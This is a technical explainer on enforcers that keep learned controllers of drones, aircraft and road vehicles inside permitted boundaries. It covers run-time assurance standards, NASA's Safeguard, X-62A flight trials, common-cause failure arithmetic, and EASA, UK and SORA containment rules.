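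CF1 differs from the share of cars that stayed inside. Suppose 100 cars are about to leave. The system intervenes for 95 of them, keeps 90 inside, and raises ten false alarms for other cars. Its CF1 is 0.88, although 10 per cent of the 100 cars got out.

For each car, the table compares the highest-scoring learned model with the plain physics model. The braking-only rows use a simpler test, in which the system predicts the car's path under full braking and intervenes if the car would cross the boundary by more than half a metre.

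| Response | Model | CF1 (Audi / Lincoln) | False alarms | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking and steering | Learned | 0.935 / 0.922 | 6.6% / 5.0% | 0.47 m / 0.36 m |
| Braking and steering | Plain physics | 0.850 / 0.832 | 7.7% / 4.4% | 0.62 m / 0.46 m |
| Braking only | Learned | 0.803 / 0.806 | 18.6% / 10.6% | 1.80 m / 0.57 m |
| Braking only | Plain physics | 0.816 / 0.783 | 13.7% / 13.1% | 2.08 m / 0.67 m |

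With steering, the learned corrections clearly helped. But a version of the physics model that described the front wheels' angles more accurately reached 0.896 for the Audi and 0.905 for the Lincoln without learning. It raised more false alarms and stayed about a metre from the boundary. With braking alone, the plain physics model was slightly better for the Audi and slightly worse for the Lincoln.

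Even the best result is far from what a hard boundary needs. The Lincoln's false-alarm rates match whole numbers of its 160 safe scenarios, so the score probably counts each scenario once. If so, a CF1 of 0.922 means that roughly four to seven of the 98 departing cars still crossed the boundary. The score also depends on the settings. The Audi's CF1 fell from 0.935 to 0.803 when the team let it use up 60 per cent of the remaining distance per period instead of 45.

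The half-metre tolerance in the braking-only test also weakens containment, because the system waits until it predicts a crossing. For a hard boundary, a developer should reverse the tolerance and require the predicted stopping point to be inside the boundary by at least the position and data errors.

### Whether the extra precision is worth the harder safety argument

Yu and Scheidegger left errors in the position estimate to future work. Their learned model reduced the closest approach by 10 to 15 centimetres compared with physics alone. That gain would be negligible for an enforcer that relies on satellites, since the satellite error bound in the example is 5 metres. It could matter in a warehouse with floor tags or local radio, where the reference can be accurate to decimetres and the operator may need every metre of floor.

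But the safety argument becomes much harder. For the margin formula, the developer has to justify an error bound, a data error, a reaction time and a deceleration. None of this is trivial, but an assessor can check the last two with a stopwatch, a tape measure and a wet test track. For a network, the developer would have to show that its predictions remain good enough for every load, tyre and road surface. The larger networks in the study have about 150,000 parameters, which the team trained on 420 simulated scenarios. The team has not yet tested the system on a real car, and names low-friction winter roads, where the vehicle needs the longest margin, as a target for its next tests.

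The design includes some protection, since the physics equations remain at its core and an engineer can switch off the learned corrections. The training method also limits how sharply some of the corrections can change when the vehicle's state changes slightly. This makes sudden jumps in the prediction less likely, but the model can still be consistently wrong, for example by overestimating the braking on ice by the same amount every time.

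Steering is also a problem because the enforcer cannot determine whether the space beside the vehicle is free. Yu and Scheidegger recommend steering only when there is enough room to the side, but they did not model other road users. Full braking in the lane at least doesn't send the vehicle into oncoming traffic.

For most vehicles, it is probably better to put the learned system inside the driving software and leave the enforcer with the plain formula. The learned system can then make gentle corrections, and if its model is wrong, the enforcer still brakes at 35.5 metres. The learned system needs its own boundary further inside so that it acts before the enforcer does, and a narrow site may not have room for both boundaries.

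## Building the enforcer and giving it power to stop the vehicle

An enforcer can calculate the right margin and still fail to stop the vehicle, for example if its brake command has to pass through driving software that has crashed. Its designers have to decide which parts can overrule which, how the stop command reaches the brakes or motors, and what the vehicle does next. Aviation engineers have a standard for such systems, and NASA's Safeguard system for drones is a detailed example.

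### Letting a simple controller overrule a complex one

The Simplex architecture pairs a controller that performs well but is too complex to be shown always safe with one that is simple enough to verify. The simple controller takes over when the complex one is about to break a safety limit. Lui Sha described the architecture in a 2001 paper. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes its purpose as keeping the safety of the simple part while gaining the features of the complex one.

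Sorting a list of numbers illustrates the principle. A fast program of unknown quality sorts the list, and a checker tests whether the numbers are in order and none is missing. If the check fails, a slow but proven program sorts the original list instead. The result is correct even if the fast program is faulty, so nobody has to verify that program.

A vehicle is harder to protect because it cannot undo a bad command, so the simple controller has to take over while it can still prevent the breach. In the district-line example, the vehicle needed 15.6 metres just to brake, so handing control to a perfect braking system 10 metres from the line would not have prevented the breach.

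### The aviation standard for run-time assurance

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269-21, applies this idea to aircraft. ASTM calls the method run-time assurance. The designer limits what a function can do during flight, rather than relying only on evidence gathered before flight that the function always works. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active, may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft and to ground systems.

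The standard uses "complex function" for any hardware or software that has not gone through accepted aviation design checks. A learned controller is one example, and an appendix describes a machine-learning autopilot. Four components surround the complex function:

1. The input manager checks incoming data and passes on only what is fit for the other components to use.
2. The safety monitor compares the vehicle's behaviour with a threshold set inside the permitted limits.
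3. The recovery function produces commands that keep the vehicle within those limits.
4. The switch passes on commands from either the complex function or a recovery function, as the monitor directs, and never from both.

The designer has to develop these four components to the level of assurance a safety assessment requires. The complex function does not have to meet that level, so its developers can update it after certification with less new paperwork. This is particularly useful for a learned controller, which developers may retrain often.

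The recovery function may use only data from the input manager. A road vehicle's enforcer therefore could not use a learned camera system's output to steer to the shoulder unless the developer could show that the output was reliable. But the standard also lets the input manager turn unassured data into assured data through range and consistency checks. These checks would catch a compass heading of 400 degrees, but a satellite position that drifts by 10 centimetres a second could pass them and be labelled "assured" despite the error.

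The designer also has to work out where the system provides protection:

coverage = conditions in which at least one monitor works ∩ conditions in which at least one recovery function works

The symbol ∩ means that both must hold. Suppose the monitor needs a position error bound below 10 metres, and the developer has tested the brakes only on slopes of up to 10 per cent. A steeper street is outside the coverage even if satellite reception there is perfect. The enforcer thus has its own operating domain, and ASTM requires the designer to ensure that the system operates only inside it.

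The formula can overstate coverage when an enforcer monitors several limits. In a tunnel, for example, the speed monitor may work while the position monitor does not. The formula counts the tunnel as covered because the brakes and at least one monitor work, even though nothing there can detect a boundary crossing. Developers should calculate coverage separately for each limit.

ASTM describes four possible outcomes, which for a road vehicle might look like this:

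- The vehicle never reaches the threshold, and the learned controller keeps control.
- The enforcer slows the vehicle near the boundary, the controller turns down a side street that leads back inside, and the enforcer gives back control.
- The enforcer stops the vehicle before the line, and it stays there.
- The vehicle crosses the line despite the braking, which means that the system has failed.

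A vehicle that has stopped just short of the line must drive to move away from it. If the enforcer just releases the brakes, the controller may drive it toward the line again, and the vehicle will creep forward in a series of stops. ASTM calls this frequent switching chattering and advises designers to prevent it. One solution is to keep the brakes on until a person has checked the vehicle and is ready to move it.

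ASTM also warns against using run-time assurance to make up for a badly designed complex function. Complying with F3269 does not guarantee approval. When ASTM wrote the 2021 edition, no accepted formal guidance existed for certifying commercial unmanned aircraft that contain complex functions.

### How Safeguard is separated from the drone

Most geofences on commercial drones run on the autopilot's processor and use its position data, so a single fault can disable both the autopilot and the geofence. Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues, in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*, give the example of an MQ-8 Fire Scout, a US Navy drone that stopped responding to commands during a test in August 2010 and entered protected airspace around Washington, D.C.

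Safeguard is a separate unit that the operator attaches to the drone. Before take-off, the operator loads the boundaries, some data on how the drone flies and, optionally, a flight plan. The table lists the main features of the 2016 design by Dill, Young and Hayhurst and a failure each one guards against.

| Feature | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| No inputs from the drone's other systems during flight | A faulty autopilot sends the unit a wrong position |
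| Its own power supply | The drone's electrical system fails |
| Its own GPS receiver, motion sensors and altimeter | The autopilot's position estimate drifts |
| Optional positioning without GPS | Buildings or interference block GPS |
| Separate warning and termination lines | The autopilot ignores the warning |
| Both lines start in the "violation" state | The drone takes off before the unit is ready |
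| Optically isolated outputs | A signal from the drone enters the unit through an output |

The warning line usually runs to the autopilot, which can then turn the drone around. The termination line runs to a separate mechanism, such as a cutter on the battery cable, so the autopilot cannot block it. Optical isolation sends the signal across a small gap as light, leaving no electrical connection through which another signal could return. Safeguard also sends the operator a diagnostic message, but it can work without doing so.

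Each line changes to "compliant" only when the unit has enough evidence that the drone meets all its limits. This default is sensible on the ground, where preventing takeoff harms nobody. In the air, the effect of a failure depends on the termination mechanism. An electrically triggered cable cutter needs power to fire, so if Safeguard's battery dies in mid-flight, the drone may fly on without protection. The NASA team therefore specified a flight-qualified battery that lasts at least three times the expected flight.

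A designer could instead use a relay that keeps the motors on only while it receives a "compliant" signal. The drone would then come down whenever the enforcer failed. This is probably the better choice over an empty field, but over a crowd it would turn an electrical fault into a crash. A road vehicle can more easily use brakes that come on when the signal stops, because stopping in the lane is usually less dangerous than falling.

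### Three boundaries around each area

Safeguard uses three boundaries for each area the drone must stay inside or outside. The operator defines the hard boundary. Safeguard ends the flight at the soft boundary, which later NASA papers call the terminate boundary. The distance between the soft and hard boundaries is the farthest the drone could travel after termination. The warning boundary is farther from the hard boundary by a factor the operator chooses.

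The soft and warning boundaries move as the drone's speed and height change. In a simplified example without air resistance, if Safeguard cuts a drone's power at a height of 30 metres, the drone falls for about 2.5 seconds. It travels 5 metres horizontally before it hits the ground if its horizontal speed is 2 metres a second, and 20 metres if its speed is 8 metres a second. With a warning factor of 1.5, the faster drone receives its warning 30 metres from the hard boundary and loses power 20 metres from it. Position errors and delays add to these distances, as in the margin formula.

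Safeguard calculates the drone's possible crash points from its position, velocity, attitude (how it is tilted), mass, wing area, lift and drag. These points lie at roughly equal distances around a hovering multirotor (a drone with several rotors), but form a fan in the direction of flight for a fixed-wing drone.

### What the proofs and flight tests covered

Young and colleagues verified the boundary functions with formal methods, which use mathematical proof, rather than with testing alone. The proof tool PVS helped them find problematic shapes and make the algorithms more robust. They also developed the software to NASA's Class B standard, which applies to mission-critical software for uncrewed space flights.

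According to Dill and colleagues, the team wrote formal specifications for the main functions and proved many of their core sub-functions correct, including one that determines whether a line drawn from the drone's position crosses an edge of the polygon. The proofs do not cover the whole device, and they assume numbers with unlimited digits, but computers round them. With the common 16-digit format, the rounding error is far below a millimetre, but a seven-digit format can shift a coordinate by 20 or 30 centimetres.

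To check the code against the specification, the team used 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Rounding made exact agreement impossible, so whenever the two disagreed on whether a point was inside a polygon, the team checked that the point was very close to an edge. This is reasonable for an enforcer because the rounding error is much smaller than the error in the position.

The million random points mentioned earlier covered one permitted area and three excluded ones, but few random points fall in the difficult places. In a square field with 100-metre sides, only about 400 of a million would lie within a centimetre of the edge. The proofs are therefore stronger evidence about unusual cases, such as a test line that passes exactly through a corner.

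The early flights used several rotorcraft with different autopilots, and included both evasive manoeuvres and terminations. In a later series at NASA's Langley Research Center, Young and colleagues flew an eight-rotor drone across a boundary many times. They left Safeguard disconnected from the drone's controls so they could record its signals without ending the flight. They found no false alarms or missed detections, but did not report the number of crossings, so the result can't be converted into a failure rate.

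Two further tests connected Safeguard to the drone. The flight plan led through an excluded zone over a road junction, at a height of 30 metres and a speed of 8 metres a second. In one test, the autopilot responded to the warning by stopping and backing away. It then tried the same route twice more, at lower speeds, and backed away each time. The drone stayed out of the zone, but the repeated attempts resemble the chattering that ASTM warns about.

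In the other test, the team simulated an autopilot failure by making the autopilot ignore the warning. Safeguard's termination signal then triggered a landing, and the drone stayed out of the zone. The team often used landings instead of power cuts to avoid damaging the test drones. But a landing needs working motors and some flight control, so this test is weaker evidence that Safeguard would keep a drone out of the zone if its autopilot had really failed.

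The NASA team reported that some of the hardware consisted of commercial products with no reliability estimates, so not every part of the device was developed as carefully as the software. The team also said that the stopping-distance calculation needed more testing on a wider range of aircraft and a better allowance for wind. It considered using deliberately high wind estimates or refusing take-off above a certain wind speed. The tests used commercial autopilots, not learned controllers. This matters less for an enforcer that does not rely on the autopilot's internal workings, but a learned controller could approach the boundary in ways that the tests did not include.

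### From ending the flight to choosing a response

In Safeguard's 2016 design, a policy set before the flight determined the response. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management* (Ancel, Young and colleagues, 2022) added software that chooses the response during the flight. Safeguard monitors the boundary and reports to a selection function, which also receives estimates of other risks, such as a weak battery or a nearby building. The function can leave the flight unchanged or make the vehicle hold position, return to base or land. If several risks call for different responses, landing has the highest priority.

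Another function checks that the autopilot can carry out the chosen response in its current state. Without this check, the selection function might command a return to base when that mode is unavailable.

The team tested the design on March 16, 2022, with a flight of about 1.6 kilometres around a triangular course. They adjusted thresholds and simulated some of the faults to trigger different responses. At one point, the software recommended returning to base because of strong simulated winds and people below. A little later, the estimated chance of losing control was the same, but the software recommended continuing because a building would have sheltered people from a crash. Near the boundary, Safeguard's first warning required the vehicle to hold position, and its second required it to land.

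The software sent no commands to the autopilot during this flight, so the test shows that the software could select the planned responses from live data, but not that the drone would have carried them out. Ancel and colleagues planned further flights in which the software would send commands to the autopilot.

The new layer also weakens the separation that made Safeguard attractive. NASA classified Safeguard's software as safety-critical but developed the risk-assessment and selection functions to a non-safety-critical class. In this design, a boundary warning has to pass through the selection function, and then the autopilot has to respond to it. For a hard boundary, it would be safer to keep Safeguard's direct termination line as well, so that Safeguard could still end the flight if the selection software first chose a gentler response and that response failed.

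### Choosing a fallback for each vehicle

| Vehicle and place | Possible fallback | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Multirotor drone over an empty field | Cut power to the motors | The drone is likely to be destroyed |
| Multirotor drone near people | Cut power and open a parachute | Wind can carry the drone further |
| Fixed-wing drone over empty land | Cut power and force the control surfaces into a steep descent | The enforcer needs its own way to move them |
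| Passenger aircraft | Fly an automatic recovery manoeuvre | The engines and flight controls must still work |
| Road vehicle | Brake in the lane | Traffic behind may hit it |
| Train | Brake on the track | The train may block the line |

Cutting power suits a drone over empty land because nobody is on board and a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone on the ground. Dill, Young and Hayhurst argue that regulators could therefore relax some requirements for the rest of the drone, provided the containment system is highly reliable.

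A power cut also needs little equipment. On an electric drone, the enforcer can cut one battery cable, and on a petrol drone it can close the fuel line. Neither action requires a working autopilot. A power cut is dangerous near people, however, because a drone that loses power at 30 metres hits the ground at up to 24 metres a second, and pieces of it may fly further. A parachute reduces the impact but changes how far the drone can travel. A drone that descends from the same height at 5 metres a second in a wind of 10 metres a second drifts about 60 metres, three times as far as the falling drone in the earlier example. A developer who adds a parachute therefore has to recalculate the soft boundary.

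Cutting power to a passenger aircraft would endanger everyone on board and would not enforce the boundary, because an airliner at cruising height can glide for more than 100 kilometres. Forcing its control surfaces into a steep descent would shorten the glide but destroy the aircraft. The fallback has to keep the aircraft flying safely, which makes the enforcer much harder to build and verify than a cable cutter.

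Automatic ground collision avoidance, which the US Air Force uses on F-16 fighters, is an example of such a fallback. ASTM uses this kind of system to illustrate run-time assurance, treating the pilot as the function that nobody can fully verify. The pilot controls the aircraft until a ground collision is imminent. The system then takes over, flies a recovery manoeuvre, and returns control when the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

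A road vehicle can stop without falling, but its enforcer still needs a route to the brakes. If the enforcer can only send a request to the driving software, it has a warning line but no termination line. The arrangement is stronger if the brake unit accepts a stop command directly from the enforcer and gives it priority over the learned controller. The developer can still let the driving software respond to an earlier warning, since it may find a better place to stop.

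### Trials with learned controllers

The US Air Force's X-62A VISTA comes close to a real trial of a learned controller under an independent limit enforcer. It is a heavily modified two-seat F-16 that the Air Force Test Pilot School uses for research. The Air Current reports that its system of "safety trips" monitors more than 200 limits. Engineers proved the system in the late 1990s. A 2022 upgrade gave the aircraft enough computing power to run machine-learning models but left the core of the safety system unchanged.

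According to Edwards Air Force Base, a team went from installing learned agents to testing them in dogfights against a human-piloted F-16 in less than a year. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, and the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Run-time assurance let the team keep changing the complex software while an older safety system limited the aircraft's behaviour.

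The trials are weaker evidence for an unattended vehicle. I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* reports that a safety pilot was on board to take over if anything went wrong. The team had no major problems in the early flights but found some differences from the simulations. A flight without an accident does not show that the safety trips work, because the learned agent may never have reached a limit. Even if the trips had worked on all 21 flights, their failure rate could still be as high as about 13 per cent per flight, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

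*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the X-62A did not integrate real-world sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The flights therefore did not test what happens when a learned system misreads its surroundings, which is the main concern for a road vehicle at the edge of its permitted area.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes Guardrails, a newer enforcer tested on the same aircraft. It blends a pilot's commands with those of a backup controller instead of switching abruptly between them. In September 2024 it passed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. These tests are better evidence than the earlier ones that an enforcer can resist bad commands, but the commands came from a human pilot. A learned controller might produce different ones, such as rapid reversals that no pilot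 would attempt.

*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) combined a neural-network controller with a safety filter for geofencing and collision avoidance. The controller had learned to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. The test was a simulation, made more realistic by a model of the X-62A based on flight data. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tested a similar combination on physical drones in place of spacecraft.

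The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that a Lockheed Martin learned agent has since directly controlled the X-62A in a missile-evasion exercise. Aerospace Testing International describes another X-62A project, Have Holidays, which added an outside supplier's autonomous agent and tested safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits.

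A more direct trial for a road vehicle would take place on a closed track. The learned controller would use its own cameras, and the team would give it faulty images or a wrong map so that it repeatedly drove toward a marked line. The enforcer would rely on a separate receiver and be able to apply the brakes directly. The team could count how many of these approaches ended with the vehicle inside the line, and how often the enforcer stopped it unnecessarily.

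## Showing that controller and enforcer do not fail together

A track trial can show how often an enforcer stops a vehicle that drives toward the boundary of its operating area. But it will reveal an event that would disable both the learned controller and the enforcer only if that event occurs during the trial. The developer therefore has to look for possible causes of joint failure in the design, and an assessor has to be able to check the result.

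### What a shared cause costs

Suppose a learned controller makes 0.01 demands an hour, or one every 100 hours, and the enforcer fails on one demand in 10,000. If these failures are independent, the vehicle leaves its area at this rate:

0.01 × 0.0001 = 0.000001 exits an hour

That is one exit in a million hours. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the demands come from a cause that also disables the enforcer, such as a corrupted map file that both units load. The enforcer then fails on all of these demands and on one in 10,000 of the others:

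0.01 × (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0001 exits an hour

The vehicle now leaves its area about once in 9,900 hours, roughly a hundred times as often.

| Share of demands whose cause also disables the enforcer | Average time between exits |
|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 hours |
| 0.01% | 500,000 hours |
| 0.1% | 91,000 hours |
| 1% | 9,900 hours |
| 10% | 1,000 hours |

A better enforcer hardly helps once shared causes dominate. If it failed on only one demand in 100,000, the exit rate in the 1 per cent case would fall by less than 1 per cent.

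Operating experience can't settle the question either. Shared failures must occur on no more than one demand in 10,000, or they will more than double the original exit rate. Showing this with 95 per cent confidence would take about 30,000 demands, or 3 million hours of driving, without a shared failure. The safety argument for driverless trains relies on a similar assumption of independence.

### Eight things an assessor can check

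The claim that the enforcer is independent is too broad to inspect. The table splits it into parts, each with an invented example of a shared failure and a check that an assessor could carry out on a road vehicle.

| Part | How one event could disable both | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors and antennas | Both units use one roof antenna, and its cable breaks | Trace the cables, then disconnect each of the controller's sensors and confirm that the enforcer still has a position |
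| Power | A voltage surge damages both units | Cut, raise and reverse the supply on a test vehicle and see whether it still stops |
| Processor | An overloaded computer delays both | Load the controller's computer fully and measure the enforcer's reaction time |
| Software | Both use a positioning library with the same bug | Compare the full lists of components, including operating systems and libraries |
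| Boundary data | One faulty update moves the line in both | Compare the enforcer's stored line with the regulator's original, not with the operator's map server |
| Actuators | The brake unit freezes and ignores both | Block the controller's brake commands, then freeze the brake unit, and test whether the enforcer can still stop the vehicle |
| Maintenance | A technician enters the same wrong antenna position in both | Read the service procedure, and require a test stop after each service |
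| Supplier | Both contain receivers from one faulty batch | Compare the makers and batch numbers of the parts inside each unit |

NASA's Safeguard would do well on the hardware checks because it has its own battery and receiver, and its outputs are isolated. Software and suppliers are harder to assess because two products with different names may contain the same chip, and separately written programs can share an error if both teams worked from the same wrong specification.

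Something outside the vehicle may also cause the controller and enforcer to fail together. *COR*, the UK Civil Aviation Authority's containment requirements for drones, calls these causes "particular risks" and lists hail, ice, snow, bird strikes, lightning and strong radio fields. Its guidance warns that such risks can invalidate a claim of independence, and that a hazard assessment of the drone alone would not reveal them.

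Road vehicles have the same problem. Heavy snow can hide the kerbs from the controller's cameras, so that it takes a wrong turn, and also make the road too slippery for the vehicle to stop within the distance the enforcer planned. This can happen even if the two units share no components. For each kind of weather and each type of street in the ODD, the assessor should ask whether it both makes demands on the enforcer more likely and makes the enforcer less effective.

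### Light-UAS.2511 clause by clause

Point 2511 of EASA's *Special Condition for Light Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2020), the European rule on drone containment, includes a requirement about shared failures. The rule uses three zones. The operational volume is the space where the operator plans to fly, including room for corrections. The ground risk buffer is the strip around it where a drone that leaves the volume should come down. The adjacent area lies beyond the buffer, so the buffer's outer edge corresponds to the hard boundary.

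- **Clause (a)** requires that no probable failure of the drone system, or of any external system that supports the operation, leads to flight outside the operational volume. EASA's *Proposed Special Condition for Light UAS* (2020), the consultation draft, explains "probable" as expected at least once in the system's life. Temporary loss of a satellite signal would usually qualify.
- **Clause (b)** adds three requirements if the risk in the adjacent area or airspace is significantly higher than in the operational volume and buffer. A drone over a field beside a town is a typical case.
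- **Clause (b)(1)** requires the applicant to demonstrate that the probability of leaving the operational volume is acceptable, given the risk that an escape would pose. The draft had set a fixed limit of one exit in 10,000 flight hours.
- **Clause (b)(2)** requires that no single failure of the drone system, or of any external supporting system, leads to flight outside the ground risk buffer. Unlike clause (a), it has no exception for improbable failures.
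- **Clause (b)(3)** covers software and electronic hardware in which a development error could directly take the drone outside the buffer. The manufacturer must develop these to a standard or method that EASA accepts.

Clause (b)(2) is in effect a rule against common-cause failures. If the autopilot and the enforcer both depend on one correction service, a fault in that service is a single failure of an external system, so the applicant has to show that the fault could not take the drone past the buffer.

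Clause (b)(3) gives the developer of a learned controller a strong reason to add an enforcer. In the draft, EASA explained that an error leads "directly" to an exit if no other system could prevent the exit. On this reading, the clause no longer covers the controller's software once a working enforcer is in place, and the enforcer's own software has to meet the standard instead.

It is less clear whether a learned controller's misjudgement counts as a "failure". For a neighbouring requirement, the draft defines a failure as an event after which a part no longer functions as intended. It adds that errors may cause failures but are not failures themselves. A vision model that mistakes a river for a road may be running exactly as its developers built it. An assessor who looks only for broken parts could miss this case, so it would be safer to treat any wrong output from the controller as a failure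 under clause (b)(2).

### Meeting the rule with flight termination

Several applicants wanted to meet the rule with a flight termination system (FTS), which ends the flight when triggered, for example by cutting power to the motors. EASA's *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022) describes a simple way to do this. An applicant who follows it can declare compliance, while other approaches need a design verification report from EASA, according to sUAS News' *EASA publishes AMC for “enhanced containment” provisions*.

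The declaration covers operations up to SAIL II. SAIL stands for "specific assurance and integrity level", a scale from I to VI that indicates how much confidence an operation requires that the drone will stay under control. EASA derives the exit rate as follows:

1. At SAIL II, the operator loses control of the drone less than once in 100 flight hours.
2. A drone out of control is assumed to be at least ten times less likely to leave the operational volume than to crash inside it. It therefore leaves the volume less than once in 1,000 flight hours.
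3. The FTS fails less than one time in 100.
4. The drone therefore leaves the ground risk buffer less than once in 100,000 flight hours.

The last step multiplies two probabilities, which is valid only if the two events are independent. If 1 per cent of the exits from the operational volume had a cause that also disabled the FTS, the final rate would double. With 10 per cent, it would be about 11 times as high. Shared causes raise the rate by a smaller factor here than in the earlier example because the FTS's permitted failure rate is much higher, at one in 100 instead of one in 10,000.

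The units are also a problem, because EASA states the FTS limit as a failure probability per flight hour, but the calculation needs the probability that the FTS fails when someone triggers it. The two differ if a failure can go unnoticed. An FTS that develops hidden faults at a rate of 0.01 an hour has about an 8 per cent chance of being out of order after eight hours of flying. The calculation therefore depends heavily on detecting an unavailable FTS. EASA says the remote pilot should be able to do this, and it requires a check before the first flight of the day at each site.

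### What segregation requires

EASA asks for segregation between the FTS and the drone's flight control system. The FTS must also be segregated from any other part whose failure could cause a loss of control, unless that failure would only make the drone crash inside the volume or buffer. In practice, this leads to several design rules:

- If a person triggers the FTS from the ground, it needs its own receiver on the drone, and its trigger unit must keep working if the pilot's control unit fails.
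- Its radio link should use a different frequency band from the control link. If both use mobile phone networks, EASA recommends different providers.
- If the FTS triggers automatically, its position data must come from a different system than the one used in normal flight.
- It may share the drone's power supply, because a drone that loses power comes down anyway. But a wrong voltage or reversed polarity must not disable the FTS and also let the drone escape.

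The power exception makes sense for a drone whose motors stop without electricity. It would not apply directly to a road vehicle, which can keep rolling after a power failure unless its brakes engage automatically.

The rule on position data requires the two systems to be different but does not require them to use different technologies. A drone with two separate satellite receivers would therefore qualify, even though one false signal or satellite fault could mislead both. EASA argues that requiring different technologies would be disproportionate, given the low reliability assumed for the FTS in the method. It also accepts segregation as enough to meet clauses (b)(2) and (b)(3).

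This may be a reasonable compromise for a small drone at SAIL II. But an enforcer that is supposed to fail on only one demand in 10,000 needs a second kind of reference, such as local radio or floor tags, because even rare signal faults could otherwise account for most of the exits.

The test programme requires at least ten activations on the bench and ten after installation. Flight tests add ten in each of two perpendicular directions, half at the lowest operating height and half at the highest. After any failure, the applicant must find the cause and start again from the bench tests. Forty activations without a failure would show only that the failure probability is below about 7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

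A further test therefore matters more. It requires the applicant to activate the FTS as many times as expected over the system's whole life, including routine checks. If a drone is checked once a day on 300 days, 300 successful activations would support a failure probability of about 1 per cent. However, all these activations use one FTS on one drone, so they are better evidence about wear than about differences between units.

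### Why EASA dropped the word "independent"

During public consultation, several commenters objected to the phrase "independent FTS" in the draft that sUAS News' *Proposed Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2511 MOC Light-UAS.2511-01* summarised. EASA's *MOC Light-UAS-2511-01 Comment Response Document* records that they could not tell whether the phrase meant a separate add-on or covered any drone that no single failure could take out of its area. They wanted EASA to allow both.

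EASA removed the phrase but kept the requirement for segregation. It replied that an applicant could still meet the rule by showing that no single failure leads to an exit, but that this would require a different demonstration, outside the document's scope. The published method is for something close to a plug-in device that a manufacturer can declare without a detailed review.

The change in wording matters because statistical independence is very hard to prove. Two systems are statistically independent if a failure of one makes a failure of the other no more likely. Segregation is a property of the design, so an assessor can check it against a wiring diagram, but it does not guarantee independence, as the two satellite receivers show. EASA still uses "independent" in the final text for narrower requirements, such as the separate radio receiver.

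COIAE, a Spanish body of aeronautical engineers, argued that a competent third party should verify enhanced containment, since otherwise it would offer no more assurance than basic containment. EASA partly accepted the comment, keeping the manufacturer's declaration but leaving design verification as an option. COIAE's concern seems justified for failures with a shared cause, because a manufacturer that overlooked a component common to the controller and enforcer during design may overlook it again when filling in the declaration.

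By contrast, the drone company Azur Drones objected that EASA had provided no evidence from already approved operations that the stricter requirements were necessary. EASA later simplified the document and removed a section on population limits in adjacent areas.

### The UK criteria

The UK sets three levels of containment, and the risk next to the flight area determines which one applies. The table summarises the main requirements in the CAA's document.

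| Requirement | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | No probable single failure causes it, or it happens less than once in 1,000 flight hours | Same as low | No remote single failure causes it, or it happens less than once in 10,000 flight hours |
| Leaving the ground risk buffer | No separate requirement | No single failure causes it | Same as medium |
| Software and electronics that could directly cause an exit from the buffer | No separate requirement | Developed to an accepted standard | Same as medium |
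| Assessment | CAA assesses the evidence | CAA assesses the evidence | CAA also checks continuing compliance |

A "remote" failure is unlikely in the life of one drone but likely to occur several times across all drones of that type. The medium level closely resembles clauses (b)(2) and (b)(3) of the European rule, including the reference to external supporting systems.

The UK kept the word "independent" and accepts an independent flight termination system as one way to meet the single-failure requirement. It also accepts an independent emergency flight control system, a tether, or a fail-safe monitor that responds when a critical function such as navigation fails. A tether is the easiest to assess because it needs no position data, power or software. The fail-safe monitor is the least suitable for a learned controller, which can steer the aircraft the wrong way while every component reports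 normal operation.

The size of the buffer can also differ. The UK's starting point is a buffer as wide as the operational volume is high, so a drone that flies at up to 50 metres needs a 50-metre buffer. The simple European method adds three seconds of flight at maximum speed to the distance the drone travels after termination. If the same drone has a maximum speed of 15 metres a second and falls from 50 metres after termination, it needs 45 + 48 = 93 metres, ignoring wind and air resistance. According to the UK rule, its ratio may be too small for some designs, and at medium and high levels the applicant must also consider weather, probable failures and the drone's behaviour after termination.

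### Containment in SORA 2.5

Both systems build on the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Version 2.5 appears to be current. JARUS's *SORA v2.5 Main Body* (2024) moved containment to Step 8, ahead of the general safety objectives. EASA adopted a European version in September 2025, and CASA's *AusSORA* (2026) adapts parts of version 2.5 for Australia.

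The operator first works out the adjacent area, where an escaped drone might fly. It extends as far as the drone can travel in three minutes at top speed, but at least 5 and at most 35 kilometres. For a drone with a top speed of 30 metres a second, this is 5.4 kilometres. The required containment then depends on the drone's size, its SAIL, the average population density in that area, and any large outdoor crowds within 1 kilometre.

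For example, suppose a drone up to 3 metres across flies next to an area where buildings cannot be assumed to shelter people and no crowd reaches 40,000. At SAIL II, the drone needs low containment if that area has fewer than 500 people per square kilometre, and medium containment if it has at least 500 but fewer than 5,000. At SAIL IV, low containment is enough in both cases.

The method thus allows weaker containment if there is more evidence that the operation will stay under control. This makes sense for a conventional drone, but evidence about a learned controller may not hold outside familiar conditions. A developer who cannot show that the demand rate is low should not use a low rate to justify a weaker enforcer.

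The authorities also ask for different evidence. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), a declaration is enough for low-level containment. At the medium level, the declaration must refer to the evidence, but the applicant has to submit that evidence with the application only if they have not used a method published by EASA. The high level requires a design verification report. The UK authority assesses evidence at all three levels, so an outsider is more likely to notice a shared component.

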